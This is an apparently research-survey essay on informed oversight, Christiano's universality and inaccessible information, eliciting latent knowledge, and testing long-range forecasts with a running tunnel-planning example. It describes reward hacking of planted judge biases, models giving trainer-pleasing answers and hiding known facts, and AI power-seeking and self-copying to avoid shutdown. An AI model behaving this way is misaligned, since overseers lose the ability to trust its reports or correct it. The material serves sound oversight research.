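Models seem to find such a weakness sooner when it is easier to stumble on. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes deliberately planting biases in a judge to watch models learn to exploit them during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models in experiments of this kind exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. An AI auditor without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which models exploited a bias.

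*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simple defence of leaving out some criteria at random during training so that the model can't rely on any particular one. Developers can also stop training early, but they need to know when. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues with a weak judge, the reward kept rising to the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked. They found a usable signal in the model's own probabilities. They had the model answer with the checklist in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In each of four runs, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked at about the same time. But the measure and the panel's scores are both based on the same checklist, so neither can reveal a harm that the checklist leaves out.

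## Finding what the trained model knows and the overseer does not

A checklist can leave out a harm that the model in training could have predicted. An overseer that rewards predicted outcomes can penalize only the harms it foresees, so it needs to know at least as much about each proposal as the model that made it. Christiano calls meeting this requirement *informed oversight* and treats it as necessary for amplification to work.

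### A plan that looks good for want of one fact

Suppose an AI can propose either of two tunnel routes that differ only in cost. In the planner's tree, the northern route costs 900 million euros and the southern one 950 million, so the northern route looks cheaper. The AI has trained on the records of several hundred tunnels and learned that when soil readings show a certain pattern, buildings sink four times in five and repairs cost about 200 million. The northern route has this pattern. Its expected cost is therefore 900 + 0.8 × 200, or 1,060 million, which makes the southern route cheaper by 110 million.

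Every soil reading is in the planner's files, but someone who hasn't compared hundreds of tunnels wouldn't know what the pattern means. The planner's helpers are copies of the same AI, so they have learned the pattern too. But if they were trained on what planners and engineers write about soil surveys, they may answer a question about the survey as an engineer would and never mention the pattern. In that case, an AI rewarded based on the planner's verdict gains by proposing the northern route.

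Christiano's examples include an AI that is asked for original work and copies from an obscure book. The overseer would have to search every book to find the source, while the AI already has it. In an online discussion, a reader suggested giving low marks to any action the overseer can't understand. Christiano answered that every action has some consequences people understand and others they don't, so there is no clear group of actions to reject. This rule would also reject actions that work well for reasons that are hard to discover.

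The reader also suggested having the AI explain its proposals. Christiano replied that an overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and the AI has no reason to give one. In debate, an opponent does have a reason to give it, though he left open whether debate works. He added that some of what a model knows comes from complicated regularities in its training data, which hints may not be enough to convey. Letting the overseer consult the same data helps, and is one reason he didn't consider the problem hopeless, but nobody can guarantee that the overseer will learn as much from the data as the model did.

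The requirement is still narrower than understanding everything about the model. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing a good line by hand, yet the resulting model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

### Universality

Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tried to define an overseer that meets this requirement. Call the overseer A and the computation it has to judge C. Roughly, A is *universal* if it is better informed than any C that is simple enough compared with A. We can find out what A believes by asking it. C may be dishonest or unable to answer, so Christiano counts any belief that we could reasonably infer from its behaviour. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves the value it assigns to a pawn.

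"Better informed" can't mean that all of A's estimates are closer to the truth, because even learning a true fact will move some estimates the wrong way. Christiano defines it by whom an observer would trust. Let E be the observer's expectations, and let E_A and E_C be those of A and C. Then A *epistemically dominates* C if, for every quantity X,

E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)],

where Φ stands for any simple fact about what A and C believe. In other words, an observer who hears both estimates will adopt A's. In the tunnel example, the observer learns that the planner's tree expects a cost of 900 million and that the AI's internal estimate is 1,060 million. If the observer now expects more than 900 million, the tree doesn't dominate the AI.

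An overseer that does dominate gives the model the right incentive. If the reward is A's estimate of an action's value and the model picks the action with the highest reward, then an observer who trusts A over the model must expect that action to be the best. In Christiano's example, C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor for an attacker, and if the backdoor will work, A will know about it. The prediction limit still applies to whatever neither A nor C knows.

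Whether A is universal depends on the observer. A has to know every fact the observer knows, so a tree built on Alice's judgement can't be universal for Paul unless Paul thinks Alice knows everything he knows. Limiting each person in the tree to short inputs causes a related difficulty, because it removes any skill that the person can use only on long ones, such as an engineer's sense that a station layout will jam. Christiano thought that one could probably still feel safe from this impoverished point of view, but he found it hard to say why without assuming the conclusion.

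Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that during training a model might search for ways to deceive people and keep only the results, like a table of ready-made answers. We wouldn't say that a table has beliefs, so the overseer has to dominate the whole training process as well as the finished model.

### Knowledge that simply works

The hardest cases come from training itself, which searches an enormous number of programs and keeps one that predicts well. Christiano considered what a tree of people could learn about that program.

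If the program draws explicit conclusions from a set of assumptions, people can follow each step, see that its predictions are correct, and infer that the assumptions are probably true. If it instead simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice in it, people also need a rule linking atoms to humans before they can learn anything about her. Christiano hoped that finding such a rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

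He was less sure about a program that fills in a large table of numbers under a long list of constraints and reads its forecast from one cell. The other cells may contain accurate beliefs about the world, but nobody would know what they stand for or why the method works. He thought a careful reasoner could probably learn to interpret the table from its record of success, but called that argument speculative. The AI that has learned to read soil patterns is probably more like this program than like the simulation. None of the practical versions of amplification or debate he listed seemed plausibly universal to him without some further mechanism.

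### Two ways to reach a fact

In 2020 Christiano described the same difficulty from the model's side. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Developers can compare its predictions with her words and train it to predict better. The model may also have a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, because that helps it predict her words, but nobody can check that picture against her thoughts.

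He calls a piece of information *accessible* if people can check it themselves using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gives the checkable answers also gives this one correctly. The second route is *transfer*. Information that neither route can reach, even in combination, is *inaccessible*. In each pair of his examples, the item on the left is easier to check and the one on the right may be inaccessible.

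| Easier to check | Possibly inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What Alice will say | What Alice is thinking |
| What a financial statement shows | How much money its owner really has |
| Whether someone is coughing | What is happening in their immune system |
| How senators will vote | Which alliances and agreements exist among them |
| What appears on a computer screen | Whether the computer is compromised |
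| The market price of a company | What its intellectual property is really worth |
| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether a part has damage that is hard to see |
| What the news shows from 5,000 miles away | What is actually happening there |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether it is correct |
| What will happen tomorrow | What will happen in a year |

The last pair concerns long-run outcomes. Christiano counts a fact as checkable if someone can test it at least once before training ends, so a forecast for year ten is accessible only by transfer. If the simplest way to predict the next day were a fully accurate simulation of physics, the same simulation would predict the next year. But a model may do well on tomorrow's passenger numbers by predicting that they will resemble today's, and that method will fail over ten years. Christiano called such transfer "kind of dicey"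 and said he didn't know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

He thought transfer was much less likely for Alice's thoughts. A model that uses them to predict her words would need extra machinery to describe them in a way people understand, and training on her words would not produce it. The same would be true of an AI that models how residents feel about their city only to predict how many of them will take the bus.

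### The believable answer

One could try to train the missing machinery by asking the model what Alice is thinking, rewarding it for correct answers where people can check and for plausible, consistent answers elsewhere. The hope is that the model learns to report its picture of Alice honestly. Christiano's main worry is that another policy also fits this training, one that works out which answer will make the trainer happiest and gives that answer.

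On questions that people can check, the believable answer is the true one, so a model that gives believable answers behaves the same as an honest one. On other questions, the model can learn to predict the trainer's reaction, since it sees that reaction in every round of training. Christiano thinks giving believable answers may even be simpler to learn than honesty. The model only has to replace the question it was asked with a question about what people would believe, whereas an honest model has to learn how to put its internal picture of the world into words.

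Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions, and people can check the answers to 900. The trainer judges the other 100 by plausibility, and in four of them the true answer sounds wrong. An honest model can get at most 996 marks, while a model that gives whatever answer the trainer will believe can get all 1,000, so training favours the second. If the trainer never mistakes a truth for a falsehood, both models can get full marks, and training doesn't favour honesty. A weak model may fail to give believable answers because it can't predict the trainer well, but this obstacle shrinks as the model becomes more capable.

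A reader objected that transfer has the same weakness, because the simplest model that gives the right checkable answers could be one that gives merely believable answers to everything else. Christiano replied that a fact counts as accessible only if the model transfers to the correct answer. If the model's answer is that Neptune weighs 100 kilograms, Neptune's weight does not count as accessible. The reader pointed out that people would then need a way to know whether the transfer had worked, since a correct answer is of little use if nobody can tell it from a wrong one. This seems right, and it applies to the forecast for year ten. Even if an AI transferred perfectly from days to years, the city would have no grounds for trusting it over an AI that hadn't.

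Asking more questions through amplification doesn't remove the problem. If every copy of the AI answers the planner's subquestions with whatever a planner would find believable, the answers will fit together and add up to a believable verdict. Christiano saw a few possible solutions, all of which he regarded as starting points. A model that gives believable answers has to work out the truth first and then decide what to say, which takes more computation than just reporting the truth, and developers might be able to exploit the difference. An earlier version of the model could also help check a later one.

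### A company run on A/B tests

Christiano uses the example of a company to show why it matters that people can't reach such facts. The company makes every decision by A/B testing, which means showing two versions of something to random groups of customers and keeping the one that does better on some measure. If it used only measures that are easy to check, it would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, research would stop, nobody would want to work there, and regulators would turn against it.

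People who can ask their AI only for checkable facts would run the world mostly on those facts, and Christiano expects them to lose ground to any AI that uses everything it knows. He also thinks people are at a disadvantage because they need access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going for them, while an AI that wants power needs access only to *some* long-term goal that is easier to reach with more influence. For example, a model that learns to predict its total reward over the next 50 minutes might transfer to predicting it over the next 50 years. The transfer from short to long periods that would help a city plan its transit system could therefore also give a dangerous AI a long-term goal.

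Christiano points out that people would still need to know hidden facts if they used AI to keep themselves safe, gather resources and leave their options open, and judged plans by the position they would be in next year instead of by distant outcomes. Whether that position is good depends on facts such as which technologies will turn out to be valuable, how strong their alliances are, and whether somebody is manipulating the evidence. A city that keeps its options open, for example, would need to know whether its reserve of money and public trust is real.

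He concluded that amplification or debate was unlikely to be enough on its own to keep AI aligned as it grows more capable, because the model will eventually rely on knowledge that amplification never produces and distillation therefore can't pass on. In the same essay he still called iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy available for scaling up. He thought it did deal with the gaps in speed, size and experience between people and the models they train, and he knew of no other approach that dealt with inaccessible information either.

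### Kosoy, Shah and Flint

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that giving the overseer access to what the trained model knows would make safe AI as capable as unsafe AI. An amplified overseer that imitates people relies on an estimate of what a person would come up with after thinking for a certain time. This is only a proxy for how people can reach their goals, and an AI that pursues its own goal directly doesn't need this indirect step. She thought there was probably an unavoidable trade-off between safety and performance, so any way of removing the step would either allow a new kind of attack or reduce performance elsewhere. She hoped for a period in which people have safe superhuman AI and nobody has deployed the dangerous kind, giving them time to build defences.

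Her argument is strongest when AIs compete. If a city uses a slightly worse forecast to choose between a tunnel and bus lanes, it loses some money, but no rival planner takes over.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, found the idea of inaccessible information important and "deceptively hard to reason about". He often thought about alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a very long time. This assumes that human reasoning transfers well from short periods to long ones. If it does, AI systems may reasonably inherit this property, and the remaining danger is that an AI applies its good reasoning to goals that people don't share. That would help with the forecast of year ten, which is mainly a matter of reasoning. It would help less with the soil pattern, because a person without the tunnel records would not discover it even after thinking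 for a thousand years.

Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, read the essay as a general argument against building AI by search, where developers look only at a system's inputs and outputs. Two systems with the same outputs score the same, so developers must understand how they work inside to know which is honest. Christiano had listed a crude understanding of this kind as one possible solution, but knew of no concrete proposal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he later founded, made it an aim to determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

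### Whether models report what they know

Researchers have since built small cases in which a model internally represents the correct answer but gives a different one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard names for Christiano's two policies. A *direct translator* reports what it internally represents, and a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong.

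After ordinary training on this reward, the model wrongly agreed 47.9 per cent of the time, about as often as before. Harris and colleagues then added to each training example a description of how easily the evaluator would accept a wrong claim. When they tested the resulting model with a description of a strict evaluator, which it had never seen in training, wrong agreement fell to 21.6 per cent on average, but three of the nine training runs hardly improved.

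The remedy is promising for errors that developers know about, since they can describe those errors. In the tunnel example, the description would have to mention that the planner can't recognise the soil pattern, and anyone able to write that could tell the planner about the pattern instead. Perhaps a model could learn from many described flaws what a flawless evaluator would want, but a test on one-digit sums gives little evidence either way.

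Other researchers try to extract the knowledge directly. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor discovered such secrets most effectively by writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model finish it.

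*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crame among several invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction. The paper's version gives a model a question with possible answers and uses the model's internal states to identify which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the test found the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.25. Accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models didn't know, so the test can help distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't. It needs no examples with known answers, which suits an overseer. But someone has to write the options, and a planner who has never thought of sinking buildings will not include them.

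### Training without any answers

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and trained models with no outside labels at all. Their method has a model label a set of examples, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, as true or false. It then searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D).

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true, and α sets their relative weight. Labels that follow a single idea the model already has, such as correct arithmetic, predict one another well. The model then trains on the labels it has found.

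The method did as well as training on correct labels in a test of mathematical solutions and in one built around common misconceptions. The second result is relevant to Christiano's worry, because a model that gave whatever answer most people believe should have done badly on that test. Models are much better than people at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, and on this task the method reached 80 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent for human judges. Wen and colleagues also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which did about as well on average as one trained on high-quality human labels.

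They also designed a task that the method should fail. They pretended to prefer any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. Residents of a city may also have preferences the model never learned, such as an attachment to a particular market square, and a method that draws out what the model already knows will not find them.

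In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods on harder material, including a method similar to Wen and colleagues' that takes less compute. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematical solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and others from a fact-checking site were true, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods seem to find whatever feature stands out most to the model, which may not be truth.

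They also tested transfer of the kind Christiano described. They trained a small detector on a model's internal states as it processed simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used the detector to tell harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, the detector ranked a harmless sequence above a malicious one 87 per cent of the time. With the 8-billion version, the figure was 67 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Someone without labelled commands would not have known how well their detector worked.

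Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but every method tested was about equally confident about both. No method was reliable across the challenges, and combining several helped only in part. The study did not test methods that retrain the whole model, so some of those may do better.

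These researchers could measure the failures because they had the correct labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such labels, a method can fail silently until something goes badly wrong. If a detector reported that the city's AI expects the tunnel to leave residents better off in ten years, it might have found the AI's real forecast or only the most common opinion in the planning reports the AI has read, and the planner would see the same number either way.

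## Testing the overseer before the outcome is known

A council that has to choose between the tunnel and the bus lanes this year can't wait ten years to learn whether its planner's verdict was right, but it can test the procedure that produced the verdict. It can score the procedure on questions whose answers will be known sooner, look for early signs of how the distant outcome is turning out, check whether the procedure's answers agree with one another, and see whether non-experts using it reach the same verdicts as experts.

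### Scoring the procedure on questions with early answers

The most direct test is to have the same planner and the same copies of the AI forecast several hundred outcomes that the city will know within months, such as next quarter's passenger numbers or whether a road will reopen on time. Their Brier score on these forecasts is evidence of how well they can predict year ten only if skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones.

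Testing an overseer on new forecasts takes as long as the forecasts themselves. Old forecasts avoid the wait but are often hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that historical long-range forecasts were often worded too loosely for anyone to mark them right or wrong. Government agencies may also have stopped measuring the quantity in question. An AI asked to forecast as if it were still 2016 has probably read about what happened since. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, describes a system that scored 0.108 on questions whose answers already existed, against a median of 0.111 for *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The review doesn't accept this as evidence of equal skill, partly because the system's searches may have turned up the answers.

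A good average can also hide errors where they matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Large groups' forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Forecasts that had 25 years to come true

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to forecast events in world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last period ended in 2022. Forecasters had judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997 they also judged 40 cases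 in which a border might move or a region might break away. The team chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance.

| Brier score, averaged over the three periods | Specialists | Generalists | Giving every case the overall rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Specialists were clearly better than generalists at forecasting nuclear weapons, and they did so without giving every country a high chance. When they put a country's chance above 50 per cent, they were wrong 15 times out of 66, while generalists were wrong 37 times out of 83. Specialists had no advantage on borders, where everybody's errors grew about two and a half times as fast with distance into the future as they did on nuclear weapons.

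*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, reports that the specialists' lead on nuclear weapons widened as the horizon lengthened. At 25 years, a specialist had a 97 per cent chance of rating a country that did go nuclear above one that didn't, compared with 89 per cent for a generalist and 50 per cent for guessing. So skill carried over to longer horizons on the subject where forecasters already had it at shorter ones. If an overseer is no better than a well-read amateur at forecasts for year five, the council has little reason to expect it to be better at forecasts for year ten.

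This is the best direct evidence on the question, but it is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the 25-year figures count two of them twice because both rounds of forecasts included them. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues say that they asked easy questions in a placid period of history. Some of the transit questions are similarly easy, since a city's population seldom changes much in a few years. The question of how many people will work from home in year ten is more like the harder questions about borders.

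A quiet period also favours forecasters who dismiss rare disasters. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and generalists put it at 13 per cent. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war in those ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73.

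The same thing can happen to a council testing two overseers. Suppose tunnels of a certain type have a 5 per cent chance of flooding during construction, and one overseer says 5 per cent while the other says 1. There is a 36 per cent chance that none of twenty tunnels floods, in which case the overseer that understated the danger gets the better score. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such events, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 4.6 and one who gave it 10 per cent scores 2.3, while their Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.81 are closer together. The logarithmic penalty fits the mistake better, but it still can't be applied until a disaster happens.

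### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, set up a larger test that will take decades to finish. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the next few years and some about 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion with incentives for good arguments did not materially change either group's views.

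By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had answers, and the institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend line. A council should therefore score a trend line alongside its overseer. If the two do equally well on next quarter's passengers, the council will have learned that passenger numbers follow trends, but very little about the overseer's judgement.

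Trends did not help the participants forecast AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that level by then. Participants also expected green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than they did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class. AI did so in September 2026. The superforecasters' good record on other subjects evidently did not make them accurate on AI, where the pace of progress was itself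 changing.

The institute also checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions was related to any particular view of the long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. An onlooker therefore could not use short-run scores to decide whether to believe the pessimists or the optimists about 2100. The correlations don't show whether the people who forecast well for 2024 will also forecast well for 2050, which nobody knows yet. The next questions resolve in 2030.

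### AI forecasters against people in late 2026

An amplified overseer consists largely of AI models, so their forecasting record matters too, and it has improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 it announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems already had.

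The leading system, from Cassi AI, is built somewhat like an amplified overseer. It writes subquestions and search queries, gathers current material, has several models forecast, and has another model study their reasoning before settling on a number. Its result is the best so far for a judgement assembled from parts on questions about the future, but nobody has published how well the system would do without the subquestions.

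Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a separate contest with new human forecasts each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was about 20 points.

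Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the ForecastBench result, disputes it, noting that the human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas they normally work in teams. The institute acknowledges that extrapolating from 2024 gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that models copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on questions taken from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

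Parity between AI and people on these questions seems well supported by two independent contests. Copying market prices is a bigger concern for long-run outcomes, because no market sets a price for the well-being of a city's residents in year ten. A system that does well by starting from such prices would have none to start from.

The council's question is also conditional, meaning it asks how likely something is if something else happens. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not tell the council what a tunnel would cause, because cities that build tunnels may do well afterwards only because they were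 already rich. To compare what an action causes with what merely goes along with it, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This will give a true answer for every causal forecast about the game, but not for forecasts about real cities.

### Early indicators

The council could also decide now which events in the next two or three years would be most informative about year ten. The Forecasting Research Institute has a method for choosing them. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked what plausible events would change their minds about the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. They turned the replies into 75 questions with clear rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters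 then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecast if it happened and if it didn't.

The *value of information* of a question is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move the forecast. It takes into account how likely each answer is, so an event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. McCaslin and colleagues express the result as a percentage of the most that any question could be worth. They have their own formula, but a version that uses squared error shows how the idea works. Let p be the present forecast, c the chance of the early event, and p₁ and p₀ the revised forecasts if it does or doesn't happen. The question is then worth

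[c(p₁ − p)² + (1 − c)(p₀ − p)²] / [p(1 − p)].

Suppose the planner thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the tunnel will leave residents worse off. Rents near the stations have a 30 per cent chance of rising sharply within two years. If they do, the planner would raise the forecast to 75 per cent, and if they don't, lower it to 25. Learning whether rents will rise is therefore worth about 22 per cent as much as learning the outcome today. Learning whether there will be a corruption scandal is worth only about 1 per cent as much, because although a scandal would raise the forecast to 90 per cent, it has only a 1 per cent chance of happening.

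The experts' questions were more informative than the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine times as informative on average among those that resolve by 2030. But all the scores were low. The best expert question, on whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffectual, scored 6.3 per cent, and the best popular question scored 0.28 per cent.

These percentages come from eight people's quick estimates of what they would conclude. They measure how much the forecasters expect their views to change, not whether the change would bring them closer to the truth. Even the direction of the change can be doubtful. One question asked whether AI systems would, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's people for over a year. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after such an event. A reader of the Forecasting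 Research Institute's summary objected that the shock might reduce the danger by frightening governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each of these questions, and that in another of its studies a group with many of the same people had expected a different type of warning to lower the risk. A jump in rents is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be the start of the evictions or could prompt the council to protect tenants.

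The Forecasting Research Institute ran a study to find out whether early events could settle a long-run disagreement. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read, argued, and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

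One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expects the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. It says a single question is unlikely to do much more, because people who agreed on such a decisive test would probably already disagree less.

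Much of the disagreement was about method. The sceptics were reluctant to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group gave them more weight. The two groups' median probabilities of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30 and 40 per cent. If a council's members differ this much about how to reason, two years of rent figures probably won't settle most of their disagreement. A verdict assembled from a deep tree of subquestions is itself an argument with many steps, so some members may discount it whatever the early figures show.

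### Checking whether the answers fit together

Probabilities must follow certain rules, and anyone can check whether they do on the day of the forecast. For example, the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Similarly, the planner's three estimates about groundwater implied a 55 per cent chance of an overrun, so a direct answer of 35 per cent would mean that at least one of the four numbers is wrong, although it wouldn't show which one.

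Risks over time follow a rule too. If an event has a probability f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 10 per cent chance every five years compounds to 41 per cent over 25 years. In the forecasts from 1988 and 1997, most people who gave a probability of 10 per cent or more for the first five years gave lower figures for longer periods than this compounding formula implies. Tetlock and colleagues think these forecasters stuck too closely to their first number. Specialists on nuclear weapons followed the formula most closely and were also the most accurate on that subject, which suggests consistency and accuracy may go together. But expertise made no significant difference to how closely people followed the formula, and a forecaster who expects a risk to fade can reasonably depart from it.

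The evidence is somewhat better for language models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make by betting against a model's contradictory probabilities. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, the trader profits whoever wins. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

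A council can therefore use the consistency check to reject an overseer, or to choose among several that nobody has tuned to pass it. Tuning would make the check unreliable, because a developer who rewards consistency will get consistent answers whether or not they are accurate. A program can always adjust a set of probabilities until they satisfy every rule, and the adjusted probabilities can still be wrong.

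### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*, is a way to reward forecasters on questions whose answers may never be known. Two groups forecast the same thing without communicating, and each forecaster is rewarded for predicting the other group's median. The idea is that if the other group is careful, the evidence is usually the best guide to its answer, so forecasters try to work out the truth. On questions whose answers could be checked, forecasters with this incentive were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. The researchers then used the method to estimate how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save, which nobody can observe directly.

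The 2022 tournament included a version of this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that some bonuses went to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The institute wants to see whether these abilities are early signs of reliable long-range forecasting, but it can't know until more of the long-range questions resolve.

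The method is attractive for the tunnel because it penalizes carelessness even when the outcome will never be known, but it cannot catch an error that both groups make. Say the true chance that most tenants near the stations will have to leave within ten years is 40 per cent, and every copy of the AI, having read the same planning reports, believes it is 10 per cent. One group predicts that the other will say 10 per cent, the other does, and both get a perfect score. The error also passes the consistency checks, because the copies put the chance that the tenants stay at 90 per cent and the chance that they leave within twenty years at 19 per cent, as the rule for repeated risks requires.

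Reciprocal scoring can penalize the one copy that notices evidence the others missed. If the other group's median is 10 per cent and this copy finds evidence for 40 per cent, reporting 40 per cent gives it a squared error of 0.09, while reporting 10 per cent gives it an error of 0. Christiano's believable answers, which match whatever the trainer already thinks, would score well for the same reason.

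Agreement between the groups is stronger evidence when they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Two groups of copies of one model could agree almost without using the evidence, since each copy can predict the others' answers from its own. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. A group of planners and a group from the tenants' association would probably be a better pair, and the council would learn the most if they disagreed. But even separate groups of people can rely on one another's opinions. In the study of sceptics and worried experts, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

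### Giving non-experts AI help

In another test, non-experts use an AI's help to answer questions that experts can already answer. Researchers score their answers against the experts' answers, which the non-experts never see. If the non-experts come close to the experts, the method of assistance can make up for a lack of knowledge. Researchers call this *sandwiching* because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts.

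Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of this kind of test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long texts that they had too little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without its help. They had no special method for catching the model's errors, so the study provides a baseline for more elaborate methods.

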